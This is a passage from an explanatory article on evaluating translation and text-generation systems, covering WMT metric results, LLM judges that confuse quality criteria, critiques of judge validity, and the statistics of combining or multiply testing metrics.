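GPT-4.1 shared first place in the per-system comparison but was in the 18th group in the per-text comparison. Sentinel-cand, in the last row, was included to check the test itself. It is given neither the source nor a reference, so it cannot detect a wrong meaning, yet its per-text agreement with the raters was slightly higher than GPT-4.1's. An evaluator can evidently reach per-text agreement of about 0.49 without checking accuracy.

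Old metrics also did surprisingly well against learned ones, which had outperformed them in recent years. Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain this result. The source texts were longer and harder than before, and the languages were more varied. The result arose partly because developers had tuned some translation systems to score well on learned metrics. When the researchers kept only systems unlikely to have had such tuning, COMET-22's per-system agreement rose from 0.709 to 0.770, level with BLEU. They warn developers not to judge a system by a metric that played any role in training it.

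Poor references were also a problem. In English to Russian, raters ranked the professional human translation that served as the reference between 9th and 11th of 19. For language pairs with poor references like this one, the per-system agreement of BLEU, chrF and YiSi-1 was 0.15 to 0.16 lower than for pairs with excellent references. For GPT-4.1, which saw no references, agreement was only 0.03 lower.

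The 2026 task put more weight on individual errors. Participants had to mark each error in a translation and label it minor or major, and WMT26 (2026) gives a formula for turning the labels into a score:

score = 100 − 10 × major errors − 2.5 × minor errors

The score cannot fall below zero. A wrong day is a major error and an awkward phrase a minor one, so one wrong day lowers the score as much as four awkward phrases. A company sending out meeting notices might want a much harsher penalty for a wrong day. The organisers subtitled their findings "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators", as cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026). The small open models they prompted as judges in 2025 had been among the weakest evaluators.

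Developers have already changed how they evaluate models. In *North Small Translate* (2026), the language model developer Cohere used GPT-5.6 Sol to evaluate its translation model, citing the 2025 results as evidence that learned metrics no longer correlate well with human evaluation. Those results support this choice for comparing systems. The judge scored adequacy and fluency separately, and Cohere averaged the two scores. Scoring them separately adds information only if the judge can distinguish adequacy from fluency.

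### Can LLM judges keep criteria apart?

*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao et al., 2024) began with news summaries that people had rated on four criteria. GPT-3.5's scores for one criterion sometimes correlated better with the human ratings of another than with those of the same criterion. Its scores for different criteria also resembled each other more than the human ratings did. These correlations alone could not show that GPT-3.5 confused the criteria, because a summary that is good in one way is often good in others.

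The researchers therefore damaged texts in controlled ways. They arranged 11 criteria in a tree, with grammaticality under fluency, for example, and designed 18 kinds of damage. Each was meant to lower a text's quality on one basic criterion and the broader ones above it, without affecting the rest. Swapping sentences, for instance, should reduce coherence but not grammaticality. GPT-4 made the changes to 1,000 summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data, following examples that the researchers had written. Forty annotators then judged which criteria each change in a sample should affect. When they had the most detailed definitions of the criteria, they agreed with the design in 94.4% of cases.

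GPT-3.5 scored each text before and after. The table gives the average fall in its scores, in points.

| Damage | Criterion it should lower | Fall in that criterion | Fall in grammaticality | Fall in coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | Grammaticality | 3.65 | 3.65 | 1.16 |
| Facts that contradict the source | Non-contradiction | 3.68 | 2.78 | 2.91 |
| Unsupported additions | Non-hallucination | 2.17 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
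| Sentences in the wrong order | Coherence | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| A deleted sentence | Informativeness | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Contradicting the source lowered a text's grammar score by almost three points, although the grammar was fine. A judge like this would give "the meeting was moved to Monday" a lower grammar score if the source email gave the day as Friday. Reordering or removing sentences barely changed the judge's scores, and reordering lowered the grammar score slightly more than the coherence score.

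Hu and colleagues then tested five definitions of each criterion: a default one, a simplified one, a detailed one, one that merely repeated the term ("whether the target is fluent") and one that described every score from 1 to 5. The results were nearly the same for all five, so GPT-3.5 seems to have relied mostly on the name of the criterion. Shorter definitions made its scores for different criteria somewhat more alike, and the detailed wording helped with unfamiliar terms such as "non-hallucination". For common terms such as "fluency", though, even a carefully agreed definition could leave the scores almost unchanged.

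GPT-4 was better at lowering the score for the right criterion but worse at leaving the other scores unchanged. Prometheus, a smaller open model trained specifically for evaluation, did worst on both. None of three interventions had a generally significant effect: telling the judge to use only the stated criterion, having it list errors before scoring, and having it check its own verdict.

The experiment is limited because GPT-4 wrote the original texts and the damaged versions and was later one of the judges, and because all the texts were in English and fairly short. The judges are also several generations old. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that newer judges are far better at recognising wrong answers, but recognising a wrong answer is a different ability from ignoring it while scoring grammar. More recently, the 2025 WMT task included test sets built to expose weaknesses, and automatic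 evaluators, some of which used language models, were still susceptible to fluent text with irrelevant meaning.

A team can run a small version of the test on its own judge by changing the day in each of 50 good notices and having the judge score fluency before and after. If the fluency scores fall, they partly reflect accuracy.

### The case against LLM judges, and the evidence for them

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) argues that researchers adopted LLM judges before finding out whether the judges measure the right thing (validity) or measure it consistently (reliability). It questions four common assumptions about LLM judges: that they can stand in for people, are capable evaluators, can safely be used at scale, and are cheap even when wider costs are counted.

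Their most telling example concerns SummEval, the set of rated news summaries that Hu and colleagues also used. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and scored fluency from 1 to 5, using a definition that covered grammar and good writing. Of three papers that tested judges against these ratings, one kept the definition, one wrote its own and one gave none. The three papers used scales that ended at 3, 5, 10 or 100. A correlation between the judge's fluency scores and the human ones means less when the judge and the people had different instructions.

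On reliability, Chehbouni and colleagues cite studies in which the order or length of answers changed the judge's verdict. In one, small changes to the text led safety judges to rate up to 100% of harmful outputs as harmless. They also note that a judge's explanation can look convincing without being the real basis for its score, and that the studies they reviewed did not test this.

Because the paper is a position paper built on a selection of well-known work, it shows that these serious faults occur but provides little evidence of how often. Its argument about human ratings also implies that if the ratings are poor, a high or low correlation with them is only weak evidence for or against a judge. The researchers still regard judges as a valuable opportunity if people implement them properly.

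The best evidence on the other side is GPT-4.1's result in the 2025 WMT task. Without references, examples or special training, it tied for first place at the system level across 14 language pairs. The test was new, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers. Its score fell only from 0.849 to 0.840 when the organisers removed systems that developers might have tuned to metrics. Claude 4 was also much better than BLEU at detecting disastrous translations into Serbian, some of which were in the wrong script. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 73%, compared with 18% for BLEU and 86% for a second human rater.

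"Neither valid nor reliable" is therefore too strong a description of judges used to rank translation systems by overall quality, but it is a fair warning to anyone who uses a judge to score one criterion on one text.

### Faults in the human ratings

The second rater's results also show that the first rater's scores are a weak standard for judging evaluators. Lavie and colleagues tested the second rater as another evaluator, measuring how well this person identified translations that the first rater had scored below 10 out of 100. F1 was 86% for Serbian but 24% for Estonian and 13% for Russian. Very bad translations were rarer in some languages, which makes a high F1 harder to reach. Even so, disagreement with the first rater about Russian was not limited to automatic evaluators.

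People may also fail to distinguish between criteria. In the 2017 study, ratings of naturalness and quality correlated at 0.81, although both questions concerned the wording. Hu and colleagues' annotators often overlooked repetition when they judged fluency, even though the definition mentioned it, and GPT-3.5 often overlooked it too. Some published papers leave their criteria undefined, and laboratories have had mixed results when repeating human evaluations. How informative a correlation with "human judgement" is therefore depends on the question, the raters and the number of ratings.

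### Do many weak metrics make a good one?

Reporting as many metrics as possible would make sense if their errors cancelled out, which depends on how strongly the metrics correlate with one another.

Suppose a team has k metrics and standardises them, so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each correlates r with the criterion and p with every other metric. The average of the metrics still has a covariance of r with the standardised criterion. Its variance is (1 + (k − 1)p)/k, which shrinks as k grows, but only down to p. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the variance gives the correlation between the average and the criterion:

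R = r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)p)

As k grows without limit, R approaches r/√p. The values below are illustrative, with r = 0.3.

| Number of metrics | Metrics overlap heavily (p = 0.7) | Metrics overlap little (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| No limit | 0.36 | 0.95 |

When metrics overlap heavily, combining ten is barely better than using one, and the correlation with the criterion never exceeds 0.36, however many are combined. The correlations in the right-hand column are much higher but hard to achieve. Two metrics that each correlate 0.3 with a criterion, and have nothing else in common, correlate 0.3² = 0.09 with each other, so a p of 0.1 requires metrics whose errors are almost unrelated.

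BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR all reward wording shared with a reference. Novikova and colleagues found that all their word-based metrics correlated strongly with each other, and that most did not differ significantly in how well they matched human ratings. The metrics that measured length, spelling and ease of reading were more diverse.

They also tried combining the two groups with machine learning, which can give better metrics more weight. The combination correlated highly with human ratings within one domain but performed poorly when applied to another. Researchers are still working on how to set the weights. *Dynamic Meta-Metrics* (2026), for instance, adjusts them to the source sentence.

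A plain average of several metrics can track a criterion less well than the best of them does alone. If one metric correlates 0.8 with the criterion, nine others correlate 0.3, and every pair of metrics correlates 0.3, the average of all ten correlates only 0.58. The formula also assumes that all the metrics are meant to track the same criterion, and averaging a measure of brevity with a measure of accuracy does not improve either measure.

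### Improvements that are only luck

Reporting many metrics also gives a team more chances to find an improvement that isn't there. If a new system is no better than the old one, and each test has a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck, the chance that at least one of k independent tests does so is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

If each metric has a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 40% for ten independent metrics and 64% for twenty. Overlap lowers the risk, because metrics that reward the same wording tend to be wrong together. Ten identical metrics would carry the same 5% risk as one, but would provide no more information. A team that skips significance tests and looks only for a higher score will almost always find one among ten independent metrics, even if the system is no better.

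A simple remedy is to use a stricter significance level for each test. With ten metrics, a level of 0.5% brings the overall risk of a false positive back to about 5%. But the team will miss more real improvements, so it is usually better to choose one main metric in advance.

A statistically significant gain in a metric may be too small for people to notice. Lavie and colleagues estimated that a gap of about 0.009 between two systems' BLEU scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, has an 80% chance of being statistically significant. The gap has to be 0.03 for an 80% chance that human raters would also find a significant difference between the systems.

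### When to use several metrics

A team has good reason to use several metrics when each tracks a different criterion the team cares about, such as stating the right day and being brief in the meeting notices. The team should report the metrics' scores separately.

Using several metrics for one criterion is worthwhile if they tend to fail for different reasons. A metric that relies on a reference is less reliable when the reference is bad, while an LLM judge that reads only the source may overlook the same errors as the system it is judging. Agreement between these two is better evidence that one system is better than agreement between BLEU and ROUGE, which both rely on references. The team can check how much each metric adds by having people rate a few hundred of its own outputs and calculating how the metrics correlate with the ratings and with each other. If two metrics each correlate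 0.5 with the ratings and 0.9 with each other, combining them raises the correlation with the ratings to only 0.51.

BLEU can stay in the table for comparison with an older system, as long as the team states that purpose and does not treat a higher score as evidence of better text. The team should also decide before the test which metric will determine the result and what it will do if the others disagree. If it waits until it has ten scores, it can choose whichever favours the system it already prefers.
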